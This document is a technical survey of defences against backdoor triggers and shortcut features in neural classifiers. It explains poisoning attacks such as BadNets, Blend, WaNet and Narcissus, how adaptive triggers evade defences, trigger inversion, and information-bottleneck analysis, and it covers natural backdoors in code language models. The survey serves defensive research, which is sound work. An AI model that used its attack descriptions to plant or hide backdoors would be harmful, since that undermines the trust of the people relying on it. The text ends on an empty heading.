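# Defences against backdoor triggers and shortcut features in neural classifiers

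## Shortcut features, backdoor triggers and what a defender can control

A neural classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, in this field usually images, into classes. Training rewards the network for matching the labels, whichever part of the image it uses to do so. If a background, a watermark or a coloured sticker predicts the label in the training data, the network can rely on that feature instead of the object, and it will score well until it is given images in which the feature no longer predicts the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning or spurious correlation if the feature got into the data by accident, through the way people took or collected the pictures, and a backdoor attack if an attacker put it there. They have largely studied the two separately.

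A neural network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can get most of the training labels right from the background, because most photographs of gulls and ducks have water in them and most photographs of woodpeckers have trees. The network may well then classify a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on pictures from many contributors. One contributor has pasted a small yellow square onto a few hundred pictures of assorted signs and labelled them all "speed limit". The network learns to classify road signs normally, but also learns to associate the square with "speed limit". Nobody notices, because none of the company's test pictures has a yellow square. If someone sticks such a square on a stop sign, the network classifies it as "speed limit". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier much like this one for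 US street signs, with a yellow Post-it note as one of the patterns, and accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%.

### Terms and scores

The background in the bird example is a *shortcut feature*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier will be used. The broader term *nuisance feature* covers any property of the input that should not affect the answer, whether or not it is correlated with the training labels. The tilt of the bird's head and the background are both nuisance features, but only the background helps predict the training labels. A method that makes a network discard what it does not need should therefore drop the tilt of the head, but it is much less clear whether it will also drop the background.

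The yellow square is a *trigger*, a pattern that an attacker adds to inputs to make the classifier give a label the attacker has chosen, the *target label*. A *backdoored classifier* behaves normally on ordinary inputs and gives the target label when the trigger is present. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the usual rates in experiments were 1% and 5%.

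A *dirty-label attack* changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as the contributor of road signs did. A *clean-label attack* leaves the labels correct, so the attacker can only tamper with images that already belong to the target class, which limits the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes of equal size, an attacker who alters every image of one class has poisoned 1% of the data. A class can therefore be heavily poisoned even when the overall poisoning rate is low, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a separate poisoning ratio for each class.

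Two scores describe a backdoored classifier. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger, which a competent attacker barely changes. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class from the count, but the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, covers the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. An ASR of 10% can therefore mean that the trigger has a small effect or none, depending on the definition used.

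The usual score for shortcut features is *worst-group accuracy*. The tester divides the test images into groups by label and shortcut (waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land and so on) and reports accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. This is usually a group in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. The tester has to know what the shortcut is to form these groups.

### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

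Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rare groups are large enough to measure.

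A standard image network classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but was only 60.0% in the worst group. The network had fitted the 56 atypical training birds without learning anything from them that applied to new ones.

In the same experiments, Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder by putting a far stronger penalty on large weights. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy then fell to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. A network that can no longer fit every example stops fitting the few that contradict the shortcut. With the same penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% when training minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). But group DRO needs a group label for every training image. These results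 show that constraining a network more tightly can favour the shortcut, but they do not settle what compression does, because a weight penalty does not limit information in the sense defined below.

Researchers still use Waterbirds, and scores on it have risen. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong. Some of the gains are fragile. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the PDE method did slightly better than its rivals on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the rare group changed.

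The other standard test, Colored MNIST, comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) and is based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network given only grey images scored about 73% on both.

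Waterbirds and Colored MNIST pose different problems. In Waterbirds, the bird fully determines the label, so a classifier that ignores the background could in principle be perfect, and the puzzle is why training does not find one. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does, so any method that only maximises training accuracy should use it.

### How many bits a feature carries

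We can use information theory to measure, in bits, how much better colour predicts the label than shape does. The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A label Y with two equally common values, like a fair coin, has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose now that a colour C agrees with the label 90% of the time. Whoever sees the colour is left with a 90/10 bet, and the remaining uncertainty is

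H(Y|C) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The *mutual information* between colour and label is the uncertainty that the colour has removed:

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The same calculation gives about 0.19 bits for the digit's shape, which agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour carries nearly three times as much information. Even in the part of the training data where colour agrees with the label only 80% of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits, still more than shape.

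Mutual information also does not depend on the direction of a correlation. In the test data the colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, which makes it exactly as informative as if it agreed 90% of the time. It still carries 0.53 bits about the label, but each colour now indicates the opposite label. A quantity computed on the training data alone cannot detect that reversal. This is the basic difficulty for the *information bottleneck*, a training objective that rewards a network's *representation* (the internal vector Z that it computes from an input X and uses to predict the label Y) for bits about the label and penalises it for bits about the input.

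### Five attacks

Much of the evidence on backdoor defences concerns a few attacks. BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, stamps a small visible patch on the image and changes its label. Blend, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), lays a faint pattern over the whole image, and 115 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 97%. Defence papers test these two attacks most often, by Abad and colleagues' count. *WaNet* (2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as its trigger rather than an added pattern. People rarely notice the warping, but networks learn it easily.

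The other two attacks, SIG and Narcissus, leave the labels correct. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), adds a faint wave-like signal to images of the target class. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses a trigger optimised to point towards the inside of the target class.

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned picture labelled "cat" already contains a cat, so the network can learn the label while relying little on the trigger. With an arbitrary trigger and no other techniques, Zeng and colleagues had to poison around 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph set, before the attack worked. Their attack, Narcissus, overcomes this problem by optimising the trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.81% with 0.05% of the training data altered, compared with 1.72% for earlier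 clean-label attacks at the same poisoning rate.

### Where triggers resemble shortcuts and where they do not

A trigger and a shortcut feature are both easy to learn and correlated with the training label, though neither is a sound basis for predicting it. How easy a feature is to learn seems to matter more than how often it appears. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in an earlier *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers with different triggers and poisoning rates and found that trigger size influenced the attack more than poisoning rate did. Networks learn accidental shortcuts for a similar reason, since they tend to settle on whichever predictive feature is simplest to learn, often early in training.

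Two surveys put shortcut features and backdoor triggers into one formal scheme. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides input features into those relevant to the task and the rest, and defines any correlation between the label and the rest as spurious. Such a correlation can come from the world (waterbirds live near water) or from how the data were sampled (only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature). In this scheme, a trigger is an extra, adversarial feature, and poisoning is a deliberately distorted sampling process.

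Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, reach the same conclusion by treating the poisoned training set as one environment and the real world as another. The probability of the target label given the trigger is 1 in the poisoned environment, whereas in the real world the trigger has no bearing on the correct label. The relation between background and label in Waterbirds changes similarly between training and use, so they argue that methods for one problem should be adaptable to the other.

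Treating a backdoor trigger as a shortcut feature describes the training data correctly but leaves out much that matters for defence. Nobody chose water as a background for its effect on neural networks, but an attacker can search for the trigger that works best and, after reading about a defence, search again. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an *adaptive attack*. Zeng and colleagues found that the trigger in their Narcissus attack contains features as persistent as those of the target class itself, so attempts to remove it reduced accuracy first. A defence that relies on the unwanted feature being simpler than the real one is unlikely to help much against such a trigger.

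Triggers can also be much rarer than shortcut features. The Waterbirds background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, whereas a trigger may appear in 1% of training images or fewer. Suppose that 1% of a ten-class training set carries the trigger and the target label, and that the other 99% is evenly balanced. The label then has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and knowing whether the trigger is present supplies only about 0.03 of them on average. But the trigger determines the label whenever it appears, and a representation needs at most 0.08 bits per image to record whether it is present. Because the trigger supplies so little information on average and takes so few bits to record, it is hard to target with a penalty on the total information a representation keeps.

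The rare examples in Waterbirds help correct the shortcut, because the 56 waterbirds on land contradict it and methods like group DRO work by giving such examples more weight. In a typical poisoned dataset, the rare triggered images all carry the target label, so there are no counterexamples to upweight. The trigger also needs a stronger effect at test time. A background usually agrees with the bird in front of it and only has to shift a close decision, whereas the yellow square has to override a clearly visible stop sign.

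Shortcut features are easier to find through testing than backdoor triggers. A held-out set of bird photographs will contain some gulls on land, and someone reviewing the classifier's errors may notice what they have in common. Ordinary test data never contains the trigger, however large the test set, so high accuracy on clean data is no evidence that a classifier has no backdoor.

Liu and colleagues found "only a few works" that explored the connection between backdoor triggers and shortcut features, and named three. One of them, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), deals with text. It uses a statistic previously used to find giveaway words in language datasets, which scores how far a word's labels depart from the overall distribution of labels, and removes training examples containing the extreme outliers. When the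 trigger was an inserted rare word or sentence, this filter caught every poisoned example in all four datasets. It did less well when the trigger was a sentence structure, and on one news dataset the word-based version missed about a quarter of the poisoned examples. However, 20% of the training data was poisoned, and a trigger that frequent is easy to find by counting. The other two papers, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense and Front-door Adjustment for Backdoor Elimination, draw on causal inference. The former trains one network to capture the spurious feature and a second to learn features independent of it.

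### What the defender holds

A defender's options depend on which stages of the process they control, and that depends on who might have planted the trigger. Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers with full control, who train the network themselves, from attackers with partial control, who, for instance, only add examples to somebody else's training data. Gu and colleagues consider full control. In their scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on a private test set before accepting it. This check does not help, because a backdoored network can remain accurate on inputs without the trigger. Retraining does not always remove the backdoor either. When they retrained a backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

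| What the defender controls | A typical case | Defences this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The data, before training | A firm sends its own dataset to a closed training service | Filter out suspicious examples; clean or alter the images |
| The training run | A laboratory trains its own network on images from the web | All of the above; change the training objective, limit what the representation keeps, or train a second network to absorb the trigger |
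| Only the finished model | A user downloads a network or buys one | Test for a backdoor and try to reconstruct the trigger; prune or fine-tune the network; screen inputs as they arrive |

Research is unevenly spread across these situations. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work on a finished model, and 33% act during training. Defences that act before training and hybrids that combine stages together make up less than 5%. Abad and colleagues regard this imbalance as a mistake, since a defender who waits for the finished model has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. The objection is fair, but many users have no choice. Someone who builds on a downloaded network cannot clean training data they have never seen, and even users who can clean the data they use to fine-tune a closed model through an online service must accept the model that results.

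Besides access to the network, many methods need examples known to be free of poison, and some need extra networks to compare against, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. A defender who can only send inputs and read the outputs cannot prune or fine-tune the network, which leaves only screening.

With accidental shortcuts, such as a bird classifier's reliance on the background, the people who train the model usually control the data, the training run and the finished model, and they face no opponent, but they tend not to know that the background matters.

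## Measuring how much a classifier relies on an unwanted feature

One way to test whether a bird classifier relies on the background is to change the background while keeping the bird the same. Ordinary accuracy does not show which features a classifier relies on. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two classifiers that both recognised glasses well but relied on quite different spurious features.

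### Testing a suspected feature

The tester starts with images in which only the suspected feature predicts the label, such as bird photos with the bird painted out. A network that does better than chance on these images has learned to use the feature. The tester then shuffles the feature across images, so it no longer predicts the label, and records how far accuracy falls. Finally, the tester reports worst-group accuracy.

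Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, carried out the first two steps for backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. One of their networks scored as follows:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.7% |
| Background only, with the object covered | 41.5% |
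| Object on another background from its own class | 76.2% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 54.2% |

Guessing would give 11%, so this network can get a good deal of information about the class from the background alone. The effect of a misleading background is the difference between the last two rows, 22.0 points. The difference between the first and last rows is larger, 32.5 points, because it includes a 10.5-point drop that occurs even when the new background comes from the right class and is probably caused by cutting and pasting. The gap between the last two rows was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, a difference that Xiao and colleagues could not explain. As a check on the method, they trained a network on images with shuffled backgrounds, and it scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone.

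A tester who uses an artificial feature can also control how often it appears in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the share of dog pictures in the training set with a patch on them from 0% to 100%. The experimenters then tested the network on pictures of ships with the patch and dogs without it. Accuracy on both fell as the patch became more common in training. This shows that the patch can override a real object and that the network had learned to rely on the patch to recognise dogs.

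Worst-group accuracy can reveal a problem that an average hides, as it did on Waterbirds. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) trained networks to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which far more women than men are blonde. Accuracy averaged 84.5% across the groups but was only 54.8% in the worst group. A training method designed to remove the bias raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and left the average almost unchanged at 84.1%. A low worst-group score can also mean that the group is hard to classify, so the shuffling test is needed as well.

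For text, shuffling a feature may produce nonsense, so *UNMASK* (2026) starts with a cheaper test on existing examples. Suppose a tester suspects that a film-review classifier treats the name "Spielberg" as a sign of praise. The useful examples are negative reviews that contain the name. If the classifier calls 60 of 200 such reviews positive, but only 80 of 800 negative reviews without the name, the rates are 30% and 10%. The pooled rate is 14%, which gives a standard error of

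√(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.027.

The difference of 0.20 is more than seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. Reviews that mention Spielberg may differ from the others in other ways, so this comparison is only a screen. The method then uses altered texts to test the features that pass. The screen also needs examples in which the feature and the label disagree, and a typical poisoned training set has none.

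### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot build any of these test sets, but can try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. This is *trigger inversion*. As *BEAGLE* (2023) explains, the defender takes a few clean images and uses an optimiser to look for a single change that moves all of them to the same label. For a patch, the altered image is

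x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where the mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, δ is the replacement pattern, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The optimiser adjusts m and δ until the classifier gives a chosen label to as many altered images as possible, while keeping the mask small. The defender repeats the search for every label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target.

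The reconstruction need not be exact. With ten clean images per class, the method in *UNICORN* (2023) recovered the corner and yellow colour of a planted patch, and a trigger merely similar to the original also activated the backdoor. The size of a reconstructed trigger can also help reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) applies inversion to encoders, which produce representations without assigning labels. Triggers reconstructed from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones and tended to gather near the corner where the real trigger was.

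*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) calls inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a US intelligence programme in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. Inversion's weakness is that the defender has to guess the trigger's form. A search for small patches is poorly suited to finding WaNet's warping, and *BEAGLE* found that inversion becomes ineffective when the details of the attack are unknown.

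A defender who also has the training data may be able to identify poisoned examples from their individual representations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, plotted these representations at several stages of training. Images poisoned with BadNets quickly formed a separate cluster. Those poisoned with WaNet were mixed in with clean images at first and separated only later. In the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that combines corner patches with image distortions, the poisoned images gradually merged into the target class.

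Another sign that an example is poisoned is how quickly the network learns it. Li and colleagues found in 2021 that networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones, mainly early in training. Some filtering methods use these signs, but clean examples that are easy to learn can show them too.

Dolatabadi and colleagues looked for traces of shortcuts in the pattern of connections between neurons. They recorded each neuron's activity over many inputs and defined the distance between two neurons as one minus the correlation of their activities. They linked every pair of neurons closer than a threshold, then raised the threshold step by step. A loop of linked neurons appears at one threshold and fills in at a higher one, and the difference between the two thresholds is the loop's *persistence*. Loops with high persistence may indicate a shortcut path through the network.

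Researchers trained 70 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data and 70 for each of eight attacks, then averaged the persistence of the five longest-lived loops. The mean was 0.099 for clean networks, 0.176 for BadNets and 0.108 for WaNet. The standard deviation among clean networks was 0.025, so the BadNets mean was about three standard deviations above the clean mean, and the WaNet mean was less than half of one above it. Biased CelebA networks also had higher persistence than unbiased ones, which supports the idea that shortcuts and backdoors leave similar traces. But the measure has no calibrated scale, so a defender cannot tell from a single value whether a particular network is clean.

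### Measuring mutual information in a network

Mutual information might be a more general measure, since it does not depend on the form of the feature. Researchers could track I(X;Z), the number of bits of information about the input X in the representation Z, and see whether it changes when a network learns a shortcut.

For an ordinary trained network, this number is useless. The network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same vector, and two different images almost never produce exactly the same one. Whoever sees Z can in principle work out which image went in. With n different, equally likely images,

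I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = log₂ n − 0 = log₂ n.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 15.6 bits, whether the network has learned the objects, the trigger or nothing. Rounding Z to a grid gives lower values, but they depend on the grid size, so any change during training may come from the rounding.

The solution is to make noise part of the network. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 and 1.01 for four images. Without noise, the output identifies the image and carries 2 bits. If the neuron adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two outputs within each pair become practically indistinguishable, but the pairs remain easy to tell apart, so about 1 bit is left. I(X;Z) then depends on how many groups of inputs the network keeps separate. The noise has to be present during training too, or the result will describe something the experimenter added afterwards.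 The measurement therefore applies to a noisy network, not the ordinary one that somebody would use.

Before researchers applied this approach to backdoors, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, used a theoretical model of infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z). They trained on MNIST digits labelled odd or even, with a small white patch on every even digit. I(X;Z) rose at first, then fell sharply as the network began to rely on the patch. The presence or absence of the patch determines the label, so a network that uses it needs only that one bit and can discard the digit. After I(X;Z) fell, the loss on clean test digits grew.

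Adnan and colleagues proposed using this fall as a warning sign. However, I(X;Z) fell much less when they put the patch on only some of the even digits. Real shortcuts, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, also usually appear in only some of a class's examples, so the warning sign is weaker for the shortcuts people most need to detect.

For networks of finite width, researchers have to estimate I(X;Z). They train a second network to give a score s(x,z) to pairs of inputs and representations, high for an image with its own representation and low for a mismatched pair. The more Z reveals about X, the better the second network can do this. One estimator, MINE (mutual information neural estimation), maximises

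E_matched[s(x,z)] − log E_mismatched[exp s(x,z)],

where E is an average over pairs. With exact averages this never exceeds the true mutual information, but a few mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate the second term and make the estimate jump about. InfoNCE, the main alternative, sets a multiple-choice task in which the second network must pick the true partner from K candidates. The estimate is log K minus the average loss on that task. It is steadier but cannot exceed log K, which is about 9 bits with one true partner and 512 wrong ones.

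Liu and colleagues compared the two estimators on artificial data for which the exact value is about 4.2 bits. InfoNCE settled faster, fluctuated less and came closer to that value. On poisoned CIFAR-10 data, its estimate of the information between the trigger's presence and the label was within 0.4% of the exact value. This is much easier to estimate than I(X;Z), because the trigger is either present or absent and the label has ten values, whereas I(X;Z) relates a whole image to a vector of hundreds of numbers. There is also no exact value of I(X;Z) to compare an estimate with.

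### What poisoned examples retain

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with built-in noise. In the dirty-label attacks, they poisoned 10% of the images. They estimated I(X;Z) for each class, treating poisoned and clean images in the target class separately. Under BadNets, I(X;Z) rose while the network was fitting the data, then fell as the representations shrank, but the network still kept more information about poisoned images than about clean ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding both the patch and the original object.

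The extra bits probably come from differences among the poisoned images. These images come from all ten classes, and a network that still encodes the original class keeps up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for that alone. The patch cannot account for the extra bits because it is the same in every poisoned image and so carries no information within that group.

Other attacks gave different results:

| Attack | Input information kept about poisoned images | Stealth score, CIFAR-10, higher poisoning rate | Stealth score, CIFAR-10, lower poisoning rate | Stealth score, SVHN |
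|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | More than for clean images | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| WaNet | More than under Blend | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | Almost none | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Label-consistent | Less than for clean images | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For the first three attacks, the higher rate is 10% of all images and the lower rate is 1%. For the label-consistent attack, the rates are 25% and 10% of the target class. The second column is for the CIFAR-10 networks at the higher rate.

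Under the Blend attack, the network compressed every poisoned image to nearly the same representation, keeping the trigger and discarding the picture underneath. The same thing happened in the odd-and-even experiment by Adnan and colleagues, where the network could also classify images without using the digit. BadNets had the opposite effect on I(X;Z), the mutual information between an image and its representation, so neither a high nor a low value is a reliable sign of a shortcut.

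The stealth score in the table measures how far the target class departs from the other classes during training, and a lower score means the attack is harder to notice. It averages I(X;Z) and the information that Z carries about the network's own prediction. Liu and colleagues use the prediction because the label is constant within a class, so Z can't carry any information about the label. At the higher poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets had the lowest score of six attacks, even though people can easily see its patch. FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and is almost invisible, had the highest score, 0.550. The label-consistent attack scored lower than BadNets in the other two settings.

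BadNets scored well because of the second quantity. On I(X;Z) alone, WaNet differed less from the clean classes (0.326) than BadNets did (0.390). The score also requires measuring clean and poisoned images separately, which the experimenters could do because they had planted the trigger. A defender who could separate the two groups would not need the score. Other defenders can only measure the target class as a whole, and at the lower poisoning rate, that class's final I(X;Z) was almost the same as that of other classes under all four attacks.

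### Triggers in models nobody attacked

Trigger inversion can also succeed on a model with no planted trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 *natural backdoors*, fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a particular wrong answer. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image network assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review could change another model's verdict from positive to negative.

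In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found natural backdoors in code language models they had trained on clean data. They used inversion to find variable and function names that would change a model's output. These names were most effective against UniXcoder trained to detect defective code, where they changed the verdict in 68% of cases on average. The average for CodeT5 on the same task was only 6%, and success rates for code summarisation and repair were mostly below 10%. Planted triggers reached a success rate of nearly 100% in defect detection.

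Natural backdoors probably result from bias in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that each of their triggers for code search and summarisation contained at least one word that was unusually common with the target output. One trigger for searches about files included "filename". Removing such a word weakened the trigger much more than removing another part of it, although the words had little effect on their own. A natural backdoor therefore resembles a shortcut feature that somebody has learned to exploit. But the evidence on biased words does not cover defect detection, where the triggers were strongest. Some of those triggers may result more from the optimiser's search for weak points than from anything in the data.

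A reconstructed trigger is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. In nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were ones that half or more of the teams wrongly flagged. Reese and colleagues did not establish that natural triggers caused these mistakes, but even a modest error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are backdoored, as in a typical competition round, a flagged model has a 90% chance of being backdoored. If one downloaded model in a hundred is backdoored, the chance is

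0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The strength of the trigger provides some further evidence. In a round of TrojAI with traffic signs, Reese and colleagues optimised patches against both clean and backdoored models. Some patches for backdoored models were in effect copies of the planted trigger. None of the other patches with the same size and position as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. But 80% is not a general dividing line, because Tao and colleagues found a patch that succeeded 93.8% of the time on an ordinary network. It is fairer to compare a trigger's strength with that of patches found for clean networks of the same design, trained on similar data.

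Representations may also help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, planted triggers moved the final representation of a piece of code by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers, and only the inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters. Those comparisons used simple planted triggers, and an attacker who knows about the test could try to design one that blends in. If the training data is available, the defender can search it for examples that contain the trigger and have the target label.

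The origin of a trigger matters less to someone using the model, because an attacker can exploit a natural one too. Defences built for planted triggers gave mixed results on natural ones, and one defence raised the attack success rate against CodeBERT, another code model, from 37.7% to 47.1%. Retraining the models to ignore the triggers that inversion had found worked much better, and cut the rate for UniXcoder from 68.1% to 1.2%, but it is not guaranteed to work against triggers that inversion missed.

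## What an information bottleneck removes and what it keeps

An information bottleneck trains the encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation Z, to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

An information bottleneck trains the encoder to maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). The first term is the number of bits that the encoder's output Z contains about the label Y, the second is the number it contains about the input X, and β is the weight on the second. At β = 0.1, keeping another bit of the input raises the objective if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the label. The layers after the encoder receive only Z, so a feature that the encoder leaves out of Z cannot affect the prediction. Some papers minimise H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) instead, which has the same solutions because I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) and training cannot change H(Y).

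### Features unrelated to the label

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) makes the best theoretical case for compression. It calls a variable N a nuisance if it is independent of the label Y, so that I(N;Y) = 0. This definition is narrower than the term *nuisance feature*, since it probably covers the tilt of a bird's head but not backgrounds or triggers.

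Suppose that Z is *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about the label: I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Since N and Y affect Z only through X, Z cannot hold more information about the two of them than about X:

I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;N,Y) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).

The last term is H(Y|N) − H(Y|Z,N). Independence makes H(Y|N) equal to H(Y), and knowing N as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about Y, so the term is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y). By sufficiency, that equals I(X;Y). Rearranging gives

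I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

If there are ten equally common classes and each image determines its class, I(X;Y) is 3.32 bits. A sufficient representation that holds 5 bits about the image can hold at most 1.68 bits about any nuisance of this kind, and one that holds only 3.32 bits about the image can hold none. The bound covers all such nuisances at once, so nobody has to list them.

Achille and Soatto also trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity portraits, with a penalty on the information in its weights. They show that this penalty also limits the information in Z. They then trained a second network to reconstruct each portrait from Z. As the penalty grew, the reconstructed backgrounds and hairstyles became increasingly random, while details such as expression remained.

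The proof depends on independence. In one of their test sets, Achille and Soatto scattered ten small squares at random over every MNIST digit, and those squares reveal nothing about the digit. The white patch that Adnan and colleagues put on even digits does reveal something, so the bound does not cover it. Repeating the steps without assuming independence gives a weaker bound:

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) + I(N;Y).

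The extra term equals the information that the feature carries about the label. In a version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each kind of bird, where the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, the background carries 0.71 bits about the label. A sufficient Z must then keep 0.71 bits about the background, however strong the penalty is, because the bird determines the label, so Z contains the label, and the label predicts the background.

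I(Z;N) measures how much someone could infer about the background from Z, not how much the network relied on the background to compute Z. A network that uses only the bird's beak still produces a Z with 0.71 bits of information about the background.

### The ideal representation copies the training labels

If the input determines the label, a two-line derivation gives the best possible score. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, point out that most real training sets meet this condition, if only because each image occurs once and has one label. Poisoned training sets still meet it, because a picture of a dog with a yellow square and the label "cat" is also one image with one label.

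Z is computed from X, so it cannot carry more information about the label than about the input, and it cannot carry more about the label than the label contains. For β between 0 and 1, therefore,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y)
≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

Setting Z = Y makes both mutual information terms equal to H(Y) and reaches the bound. For β strictly between 0 and 1, every other optimum is the same label under different names, possibly with irrelevant noise added. Y is the label in the training file, so the ideal bottleneck reproduces the attacker's labels as faithfully as the correct ones.

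Adjusting β does not help, because every value between 0 and 1 has the same optimum, and above 1 the best choice is a constant Z that carries no information. At exactly 1, many representations tie, including one that passes on the label for a random half of the images and a blank for the rest. Kolchinsky and colleagues call such solutions uninteresting because they save bits by discarding labels at random rather than by finding better features. They also show that approximately the same problem arises when the input nearly determines the label.

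The proof describes the optimal encoder, and a trained network may be far from it. The proof also determines Z only for inputs that occur in the training data. A network could reproduce the poisoned labels by memorising individual images, and a new image with the trigger might then not activate the backdoor. In practice, networks learn the trigger because it is much easier than memorising images, but this results from how they learn, not from the bottleneck.

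### A poisoned training set in numbers

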